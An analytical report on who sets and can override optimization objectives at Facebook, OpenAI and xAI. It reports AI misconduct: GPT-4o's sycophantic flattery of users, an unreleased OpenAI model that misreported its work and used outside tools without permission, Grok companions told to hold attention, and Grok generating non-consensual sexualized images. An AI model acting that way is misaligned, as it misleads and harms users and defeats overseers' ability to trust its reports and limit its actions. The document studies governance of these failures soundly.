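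Some employees had a good argument for caution. They pointed out that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts that provoke it may be essential to movements against corrupt governments. But weighting the reactions equally was also a judgment. By counting an angry face as four likes, Facebook treated anger as a reason to show people more of the same thing, even though Zuckerberg had once told a user to express dislike with that emoji.

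The integrity team could demote individual posts by reducing their ranking scores, but this had limited effect on the highest-scoring posts. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that the scores had no upper limit. An average post scored in the hundreds, but a few scored as much as a billion. If a demotion halved a billion-point score, the post still had 500 million points and stayed at the top of the feed. The team needed a cap on the scores or different weights to deal with such posts, and it could not impose either on its own.

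In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and that September it approved a weight of zero for the angry reaction. Further research had found that people disliked receiving angry reactions to their posts, whether from friends or strangers. Metz quotes a July 2020 document according to which staff had discussed weights of zero and 0.5 with the communications department to see which would be more "externally defendable." The communications department therefore had a say in setting a ranking weight.

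After the change, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence. Users' activity on Facebook was unaffected. About fourteen months had passed since the first proposal to reduce the weight.

Critics thought the Post's article exaggerated the importance of the angry emoji. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused the newspaper of misinforming its readers, and Reason (2021) objected that "love" had received the same extra weight and was far more common. People clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so at equal weights love contributed about 25 times as many points across the site. Reason's objection is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook singled out anger for promotion, but it does not rebut the data scientists' finding. Because a feed ranks posts against one another, a reaction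 that is rare overall can still lift the posts where it is concentrated, and angry reactions were concentrated on the posts that Facebook was trying to suppress.

### "Bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), a New York Times article, describes another project in which Facebook tried to measure harm by asking users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people.

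A team of engineers and data scientists trained a model to predict that answer and used its predictions to rank posts lower in the feed. They called the experiments "P(Bad for the World)," for the probability that a user would judge a post to be bad for the world. In early tests, people saw less objectionable material but opened Facebook less often. The team wrote in its summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions." They then lowered a larger set of posts, each by a smaller amount. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. Roose and colleagues do not give the size of either effect, so readers cannot tell how much harm reduction the company gave up or how many visits it kept.

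Sessions worked here as a guardrail metric. Facebook's staff did not have to argue that the stronger version was a mistake. The team redesigned the model after seeing sessions fall, and the summary that Roose and colleagues quote mentions no order from an executive. A company can therefore protect its objective without anyone using a veto, if the people proposing changes know which metrics they may not lower.

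Roddy Lindsay, a technology executive writing in The Information, argued that surveys of this kind were a promising way to train ranking models and that Facebook should accept a short-term loss to use them. The survey is imperfect too, because people can disagree about what is bad for the world, and groups of users could learn to vote against their opponents' posts. But it did not depend on engagement, so it could reveal a problem that MSI would record as success.

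Zuckerberg was willing to change the ranking quickly in an emergency. Several days after the November 2020 US presidential election, as false claims of fraud spread on the site, he agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality," Facebook's internal score for the quality of publishers' journalism. The change made large mainstream outlets more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said there had never been a plan to make the changes permanent.

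Other departments could block proposals for reasons unrelated to engagement. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an internal post from August 2019 saying that Facebook had dropped an update intended to favor high-quality news because it wanted to avoid charges of bias against conservatives. In August 2020 an employee wrote that the public relations department and News Feed's policy team had apparently rejected another fix for fear of similar accusations. Facebook had earlier denied withholding any News Feed change because of its effect on one political party, and it declined to comment on the discrepancy. Rosen also denied to Roose and colleagues that political concerns or lost usage had led the company to shelve two other integrity projects.

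### Whether a fix should have to preserve MSI

Zuckerberg's condition for extending the downstream change has a reasonable defense. Facebook had adopted MSI because it believed that interaction was good for people, and its surveys gave some support to the weights. If a correction eliminated many conversations between friends, that would be a loss by the company's own standards. The integrity team was responsible for reducing harm and had less reason to count such losses, so someone with a wider view had to weigh them. Fama and Jensen's principle that different people should propose and ratify decisions also supports this division. Zuckerberg accepted the civic and health version, allowed further tests and objected only to a "material" loss.

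The condition was flawed because it judged corrections by MSI, the metric in dispute. The integrity team had complained that MSI counted hostile and misleading interactions as meaningful. A model that predicts comments and shares raises MSI by showing people posts likely to produce them, so removing the model should lower MSI, whether the lost comments were supportive or hostile. The more a correction reduced the spread of popular but harmful posts, the more likely it was to fail the condition. YouTube's leaders had avoided this problem in 2012 by changing the measure of success along with the ranking.

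An experiment on News Feed's videos shows how far MSI could drift from its original purpose, which was partly to reduce passive video viewing. A researcher tried turning off autoplay, which starts videos without a click, in the hope that people would post more. Cameron and colleagues summarize the conclusion that turning it off everywhere might be good for well-being but would be difficult because it would immediately damage MSI and lose longer sessions. MSI had become a reason to keep autoplay, even though autoplay contributed to passive viewing.

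Facebook's A/B tests may also have made corrections look worse than they were. If 1 percent of users get a feed that no longer rewards anger, a political party has no reason to soften its posts, because the other 99 percent still see the old ranking. The test would measure the lost interactions at once but miss any improvement that depended on publishers and parties changing their behavior. According to the April 2019 report, their behavior was a large part of the harm.

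The business case for protecting MSI had weakened too. Early in 2019, a year before Stepanov's memo, Facebook's ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. Corrections did not always cause the losses Facebook feared. The change to the angry reaction did not, although the first "bad for the world" model did reduce sessions. Facebook could learn a correction's effect only by testing it, and waiting to do so harmed users.

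On balance, the objection shows that MSI was the wrong measure of losses, but not that Facebook should have had no limit on them. Facebook could have kept a limit and measured losses with something that did not reward hostile comments, such as its own surveys of whether posts were worth people's time. It could also have corrected the metric first, as it partly did in the autumn of 2020, when it planned to stop counting angry reactions, deleted comments and single-character comments. Once angry reactions earned no points, a change that reduced them no longer looked like a loss. But the integrity team did not have the power to redefine MSI.

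### Facebook's replies and the change of August 2021

Facebook disputed the larger claims about MSI's effects. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said Andy Stone, a spokesman, who pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering who oversaw News Feed ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had an integrity team for this reason. His answer is sound, but it doesn't address what happens when the integrity team concludes that the optimization itself needs to change. Joe Osborne, another spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that Facebook never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the employees who had spoken to them had no authority over decisions.

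In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was gradually expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Hagey and Horwitz call this similar to the fix Zuckerberg had declined to apply broadly nearly a year and a half earlier. Backstrom said the company had decided that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. The change followed user surveys and criticism of Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, so it is hard to say how much the integrity team's earlier evidence contributed. The change covered only politics, and a classifier for political content could have the same gaps as the one for civic content.

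After a hearing in April 2021, a few months before that announcement, US Senator Coons sent the company written questions. One asked how Facebook resolves tensions between its main goal metrics and its integrity metrics, "and who makes those decisions?" Meta (2023), as the company was by then called, replied nearly two years later that its process aimed at building the best app over the long term and that safety was an important part of assessing an app's health. It named no person, team or procedure. Meta also described an "Integrity Review" in which staff from several departments evaluate many proposed changes before launch. It did not say whether the reviewers can block a launch, or whether they review the existing objective as well as changes to it. The question of what outsiders may require later came up in court, including in the case that led to the New Mexico judgment of 2026.

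### What Meta says its feed optimizes now

Meta's public explanation of how Feed ranks posts, online in 2026, no longer gives interaction as the main purpose. Meta says its goal is to show people posts they find valuable, and that it combines its predictions to make Facebook valuable "in the long-term." The explanation mainly covers posts from friends, groups and pages a user already follows. Meta adds recommended posts from other sources afterwards.

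The system combines the results of more than 100 prediction models into a "relevance score." Some predict whether a user would say in a survey that a post was worth their time. A predicted angry reaction, which Facebook once counted as five likes, now reduces a post's distribution.

But much of the 2018 design remains. Meta sorts its models into three groups by how well they identify valuable posts, and it tends to use the top group most. That group includes models that predict how likely a user is to "meaningfully interact" with a post and how many further comments or replies the post will get if the user comments on it or shares it. The second prediction closely resembles downstream MSI. The "worth your time" prediction is in the middle group, along with the predicted number of further shares. Meta does not publish the weights, which vary with the person and the post, so outsiders cannot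 tell how often the survey answers would outweigh an expected argument in the comments.

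## OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the chatbot flatter its users. When one person mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," it replied that the idea had potential. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or helpful. A team of OpenAI's specialists had objected before the launch, and the company withdrew the update within days of releasing it.

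OpenAI gave its account in a short statement on April 29 and a longer post-mortem on May 2, but named no one who took part in the decision. The other main source is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The investigation identifies the competing versions of the model, the team that objected and the executive overseeing the update.

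### How the objective changed

To update ChatGPT's model, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. The April changes concerned user feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data, among other things. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give responses.

In its post-mortem, OpenAI tentatively concluded that the flattery arose because the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check." User feedback probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company did not explain what the primary signal measures or how much weight each signal has.

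Two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together, as an invented example shows. Suppose the model can answer a question about a weak business plan with a candid reply or a flattering one. The candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal, 0.5 on the new thumbs signal and 0.5 on a second new signal. The flattering reply scores 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Each new signal has half the weight of the primary one.

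| Signals in the objective | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Primary and thumbs | 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 | 0.50 + 0.45 = 0.95 |
| Primary and second new signal | 0.80 + 0.25 = 1.05 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 |
| All three | 1.30 | 1.35 |

The candid reply still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, but the flattering reply scores higher when both are added, so training then favors flattery. Together, the new signals reduce the primary signal's share of the total to half, even though its weight is unchanged. A team that tested the changes one at a time would have approved both. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before launch, but none of its launch tests tracked sycophancy.

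Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, saying that staff who examined the update afterwards found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different failures of authority. If one weight was too high, someone chose it and someone else could have refused it. If the problem came from how the changes interacted, each approval may have been reasonable, and only a person responsible for the combined changes could have prevented it.

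User approval had been part of GPT-4o's training long before April. Willison was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), OpenAI was already training the model on users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization."

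People who worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that prerelease versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But an anonymous version did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose the better of two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. Engineers kept relying on them in later updates because GPT-4o was so popular with users. The thumbs data therefore added another measure of approval to an objective that already included one.

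### The decision to launch

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who had previously worked on products at Dropbox and Instacart, oversaw the April update. In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial among colleagues who judged their work by how impressive the research was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success and a goal metric for the product team.

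Engineers built many candidate versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Some of these tests were what OpenAI calls offline evaluations, which use prepared questions instead of live users. They cover subjects such as math, coding and personality, and OpenAI treats them as a proxy for how useful a model is. In April the results generally looked good, including those on behavior.

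OpenAI's safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users trying to cause harm, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (making up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block releases. The blocking tests were therefore poorly suited to catching a model that harmed well-meaning people by agreeing with them.

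OpenAI then tried the remaining candidates on a small share of users in an A/B test. A version known internally as HH performed best. According to four employees, users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's post-mortem lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as the kinds of data it examines in these tests. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them in a test, so a good rating could not show whether the answers had improved. Flattery could also raise usage, although that was a different measure.

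The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the remaining check, a "vibe check" in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team said HH felt off, was too eager to keep conversations going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

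OpenAI's account of the objection is milder. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt the behavior was "slightly off," but says that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion was separate from the formal test. An executive told only that the tone seemed slightly off would have had less reason to stop the launch than one told that the model flattered people. Neither account establishes what the decision-makers had been told.

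OpenAI described the choice as whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers." It released HH because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Turley oversaw the update, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced it on X, but neither fact shows who gave final approval. The post-mortem says only "we decided." Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US government technology officials, still listed who authorized the release as an open question in July. The outcome suggests that the Model Behavior team could advise on the launch but not block it.

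OpenAI ran vibe checks to find problems that its evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so good results on those tests were a poor reason to discount the testers' objection to HH. Willison considered discounting it the biggest mistake of the episode. There was still a reasonable case for releasing HH, because a few specialists' unease is weak evidence and they may dislike changes that help users. A company that let any tester stop a release would also release very little.

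The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, already included a rule against sycophancy that could have helped settle the matter. But OpenAI's staff were still working on a launch test of whether a model complied, whereas its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

### Five days from launch to rollback

OpenAI reversed the update quickly:

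- Thursday, April 24: OpenAI begins the rollout.
- Friday, April 25: It completes the rollout, and Altman announces that the update has improved "both intelligence and personality."
- Sunday, April 27: After two days of monitoring, it concludes that the model is not behaving as intended. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that guide the model in every conversation.
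- Monday, April 28: It starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours.
- Tuesday, April 29: It publishes its first statement.

The power to halt worked well once users had made the problem public, but it could only restore an existing version. OpenAI went back to one from late March, known internally as GG, and described its behavior as "more balanced." But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them.

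OpenAI did not go back further than GG because GG had improved at math, science and coding. Restoring an older chatbot brings back all of its strengths and weaknesses, so OpenAI had to choose between a less flattering model and a more capable one. It chose GG, the more capable model, and hundreds of millions of people a day again used it by default.

### The slower correction

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to revise how it used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." YouTube states almost the same goal for its recommendations, and both companies have the same difficulty measuring it. A user can click a thumbs-up in a second but may take months to find out whether the advice was any good. Georgetown Law noted in July that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes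 and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

According to Schechner and colleagues, OpenAI declared a "code orange" over sycophancy that spring, marking it as an urgent priority below "code red," and assigned more resources to it. The company later said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. But the main correction for users came with a new default model, GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, which was 101 days after the rollback began. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

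The delay mattered because some people in serious distress were using ChatGPT for many hours a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with it; nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases do not show how many crises ChatGPT caused or how many an earlier correction would have prevented. OpenAI and others say it is unclear how much chatbots contribute to such crises and whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

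OpenAI was also poorly equipped to notice the harm. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, and Altman asked colleagues to look into the emails.

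OpenAI also had some reason to question its goal metric. In the fall of 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the finding does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. But it does mean that OpenAI could not take a rise in daily use as a sign that people were better off.

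### The promise to block launches

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to stop a release. It also committed to acting on qualitative evidence "even when metrics like A/B testing look good." Under this rule, the Model Behavior team's objection could have blocked HH.

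The promise did not specify who would judge the evidence or make the final decision. A reviewer could reject a finished model, but OpenAI did not give anyone outside the product and training teams a say over the reward signals or the goal metric. The same objective could therefore keep producing models that reviewers had to reject.

GPT-5 was an early test of the promise and did fairly well on safety. Common Sense Media, a child-advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 still could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. Many users disliked its colder tone, and Altman brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. This respected their choice and left the safer model as the default, but it also let user demand restore a model whose agreeableness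 OpenAI had just tried to correct. Schechner and colleagues mention no behavior review before GPT-4o's return.

That same month, OpenAI reorganized the team that had objected to HH. A TechCrunch report, *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, moved the Model Behavior team of about 14 people into Post Training, a larger group that improves models after their initial training. The team would now report to Post Training's leader, Max Schwarzer. Joanne Jang, who had founded Model Behavior, left it to start what TechBriefly (2025) describes as a new research group working on interfaces.

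The move would let specialists work beside the people choosing reward signals and object while a model is still in training, when it is easier to change. But they would also report to the person responsible for the models they judged. Fama and Jensen's argument for separating the management of a decision from its control applies directly to this arrangement.

### Code Orange and code red

In October 2025 Turley declared a new "Code Orange," this time over competition. He told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5 percent by year's end.

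OpenAI continued its safety work. That month it reported that, after changes to GPT-5, responses fell short of its guide for mental health conversations 65 percent less often. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company aimed to help users thrive and watched whether they returned because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to." But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, as the test of HH had shown. A company can set a growth target and still keep a promise to block bad launches, but the target makes blocking them harder for whoever has to do it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no guardrail metric for sycophancy alongside the 5 percent goal.

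Altman went further in early December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's model on LM Arena. In a memo, he declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. The Associated Press reported that the company would delay work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse. His top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals," and he gave the top of LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be.

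Schechner and colleagues interpret this as an instruction to rely more on data such as one-click feedback, the kind of training data that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. "Better use" could also mean filtering the feedback or combining it with other evidence. But the reference to LM Arena supports their reading, because models rise in its rankings by giving answers that visitors prefer on the spot. One person who worked on the model said training on user signals had also produced a "wow" increase in daily active users.

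According to the same report, Altman thought OpenAI had mitigated the worst effects of this approach. A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT could be warm "without it becoming overly agreeable." The memo does not show that later models flattered people more.

The reporting by Schechner and colleagues is the clearest evidence of who could redefine the objective. Altman asked for a change in how user feedback shaped the models, and the reporting mentions no safety or behavior team whose approval he needed. Executives also overruled employees who wanted to postpone the next model, GPT-5.2, so they could improve it, though the reporting does not connect that request to sycophancy.

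### The launch OpenAI canceled

The best evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise came in September 2026, when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) describes concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, and OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

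Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had regressed in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, thought this sounded less like a model going rogue than one that "mostly just screwed up." That makes the cancellation more relevant to the 2025 promise, which was about everyday behavior problems and explicitly listed deception.

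HH was a harder case than GPT-6.1 Astra because its critics had only their impressions, while the measurements supported a launch. Astra's critics could point to its poor results on OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want. OpenAI has therefore shown that it will stop a model that fails a behavior test, but it has yet to show publicly that it will stop one when the tests look good and experienced staff still object. The commercial incentives also differed, since customers dislike an agent that lies about its work but often enjoy flattery.

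### The Model Spec as a statement of intent

The Model Spec is the closest thing OpenAI has to a written account of its intended outcome for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how the company's models behave. The Spec leaves out the details of training, which may change while the desired behavior stays the same. Readers can therefore learn from it that ChatGPT should not flatter people, but not how much weight a thumbs-up has in training.

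The Spec contains one commitment about the objective. OpenAI says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site." Someone must still decide which time is beneficial. A goal like the one in the Code Orange memo also would not plainly break the commitment, because it concerns the number of daily users rather than time on the site.

If training teaches a model to depart from the Spec, OpenAI says it treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behavior or the Spec. Revising the Spec is sometimes right, because experience may show that a rule is bad. But it also lets the company close a gap between behavior and intent by changing the intent, so authority over the Spec is part of the power to redefine what the model should do.

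OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values. The foundation is being faithful to what people intend, and the other four are minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency and acting with care. The new text, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. Correcting for thumbs-up data carries both risks. A company that stops trusting immediate approval needs another view of what is good for users, and that view may be mistaken or paternalistic.

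Under OpenAI's rewritten rulebook, the model should still not tell people what it thinks they want to hear (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). But OpenAI has dropped most of the detailed guidance on style and will let style adapt to what people prefer (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). This could make it harder for testers to object to a model's tone, as some did with HH, because they would have fewer written rules to cite unless they could show that the tone amounted to flattery.

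Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in practice and complains that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. The larger problem in April 2025 was that training rewarded the sycophancy the Spec prohibited. OpenAI has since made such gaps easier to detect by publishing test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. It reports that newer models comply better, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules. It acknowledges that its models still do not fully reflect the Spec.

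### Who approves model behavior now

OpenAI has explained how it approves changes to the Spec, but without naming anyone. Any employee may comment or propose a change, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Staff from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other departments contribute. The company says they can often reach real consensus once they have written down the tradeoffs precisely. It does not say who decides when they cannot, and its account does not cover how reward signals are chosen or launches are approved.

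The people involved in those decisions changed repeatedly in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, took permanent control of product strategy, according to The Key Executives, and the company put ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its service for developers under one product team. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems during the events of 2025, left in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also reports that the head of ethics and a former head of mission alignment left, and cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganization. Jain was leading safety systems by September, a month before OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

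OpenAI has also placed its safety organization inside research. Chen argues, according to The Next Web, that this involves safety staff in decisions about a model from the start, instead of making them a final checkpoint before launch. Critics reply that a safety team reporting inside research has less independence. Chen's arrangement could have helped in April 2025, when the damage began with the choice of signals and a late objection failed to stop it. But the same department now trains the models, shapes their personality and checks their safety. A dispute over a reward signal could end without anyone outside research hearing about it, while a dispute with the product team would have to go to someone above both, such as Altman.

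## xAI and X, where the owner sets the metric

Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and founded the AI company xAI in 2023. He later merged X into xAI. At both companies he promoted a measure of how long people use the product: total user seconds at X, and "user active seconds" for xAI's chatbot, Grok. The main evidence for the X metric is Musk's own posts. The evidence for the Grok metric comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post, which also obtained internal documents about related changes at xAI.

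### Total user seconds at X

In 2023 Musk said the company should optimize for "unregretted true human user minutes," as Gizmodo reported. This is a reasonable statement of an intended outcome, since it excludes bots and time that people wish they had spent elsewhere. That October he described what the system did more simply, telling users that posts with links got less attention because the algorithm "tries to optimize time spent" (Axios, *Musk says X discourages links in posts*, 2023). By this measure, a link to an excellent article counts against the post because it takes the reader away from X.

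In January 2024 Musk posted a graph of total user seconds, with a seven-day average of 360.7 billion. If that is a daily figure, it comes to about 100 million hours, a tenth of what YouTube reached in 2016. He called cumulative seconds on the phone apps the "hardest to game" of the usage measures. A person at X made the same case to Robison (2024), in *Elon Musk's new 'user seconds' metric is another curious chapter*, saying that a count of daily or monthly users includes any bot that stays logged in. Robison thought the metric was vague, perhaps on purpose. No competitor published it, the holidays might have inflated it, and it favored a site whose remaining users were mostly heavy users.

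Keeping out bots also doesn't prevent people from gaming the metric by posting whatever is hard to stop reading. Musk, who had the power to redefine the objective, publicly acknowledged in January 2025 that its proxy had drifted in this way. Social Media Today quotes his post saying that the goal was "unregretted user-seconds" and that negativity on X "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time." He promised a change to favor informative and entertaining posts.

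Musk did not say how X would tell regretted seconds from the rest. In 2023 he had asked visitors to his page to vote on whether their time on the site had improved over six months. Gizmodo reported 49.5 percent for "better" and 38.2 percent for "worse", though its full set of results adds up to more than 100 percent. People who had already given up on the site were unlikely to vote. In June 2026 Musk and Nikita Bier, a product executive at X, said the recommendation algorithm needed rethinking. *Musk and Bier say X needs to rethink its recommendation algorithm* (2026) criticizes the feed for following topics so closely that it shows few posts from the accounts a person has chosen to follow.

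### User active seconds at xAI

Musk left his US government post in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI's offices, sometimes sleeping there. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that he championed user active seconds, a measure of how long people spend talking with Grok, "in meeting after meeting." During the same push for popularity, xAI released flirtatious AI companions and loosened its restrictions on sexual material. The evidence for these claims varies.

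| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Musk championed user active seconds | Two unnamed people |
| xAI asked staff to agree to work with sexual and other disturbing content | A copy of the waiver, and two former employees |
| By summer 2025 xAI had dropped its advice that staff skip sexual material when reviewing Grok's outputs | Unnamed people: three for the old advice, two for the change |
| xAI instructed its companions to hold users' attention | Source code from Grok's website, which the newspaper verified |
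| X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the tools could produce illegal images | Two unnamed people |
| xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025 | Two unnamed people |

The documents are good evidence of what xAI asked of its staff and its chatbots. Accounts of Musk's part in choosing the metric and of management's response to the warnings come from unnamed people, whose possible grievances readers can't check. Musk and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one.

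One of the companions' instructions was to revive a stalled conversation with a fun question or a random story. An instruction like this can raise conversation time without any retraining. It has little to do with xAI's stated mission of accelerating scientific discovery, or with the "truth-seeking" purpose that Dodds's *Inside Grok's pivot to porn* contrasts with the company's later direction. If one user gets a correct answer and leaves after 40 seconds, while another gets a muddled answer and spends five minutes asking follow-up questions, the second conversation counts seven and a half times as much when the metric is conversation time.

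Musk may have wanted Grok to be popular. It had ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps, and conversation time is a fair measure of popularity. If popularity was his goal, the metric had not drifted from it. An employee who disagreed could only have cited the company's mission, and would have had to make that argument to Musk, who founded the company.

### The images of early 2026

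In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into X, where anyone with an account could use them. Users soon produced sexualized images of real people without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit and longtime critic of Musk, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Musk said that he was not aware of any naked underage images, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that the company immediately fixes any bug that lets one through.

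A person who worked on the image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to sexualize photographs of people had been common since the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 percent of them. Users also complained, and one post about the problem in June drew more than 27 million views. In early December, the month of the launch on X, three senior leaders responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced that they were leaving.

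User active seconds probably contributed less to this episode than to the companions, because editing a photograph takes one short request and adds little conversation time. The general drive for users and the weak restrictions explain it better. But the metric could not have revealed the harm, because it measures how long people use Grok, not how its images affect the people who appear in them. Musk's more careful formula for X would have had the same gap, since someone who makes such an image may not regret it. Meanwhile, Grok's average daily downloads in the first 19 days of January were 72 percent higher than in the same days of December, partly because of publicity about the scandal, and Musk posted about "heavy usage growth."

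X at first called the images "isolated cases" and said it had fixed a failed safeguard (Knobloch, *Media report*), but Grok kept producing them. On January 9 xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Critics called the limit "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). The separate Grok app still let people generate images without a subscription, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

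Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists possible fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Musk complained that critics wanted an "excuse for censorship," as quoted in Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. Within days, X announced that it would stop users from creating images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. Ofcom called X's measures a "welcome development" on January 15 but continued its investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

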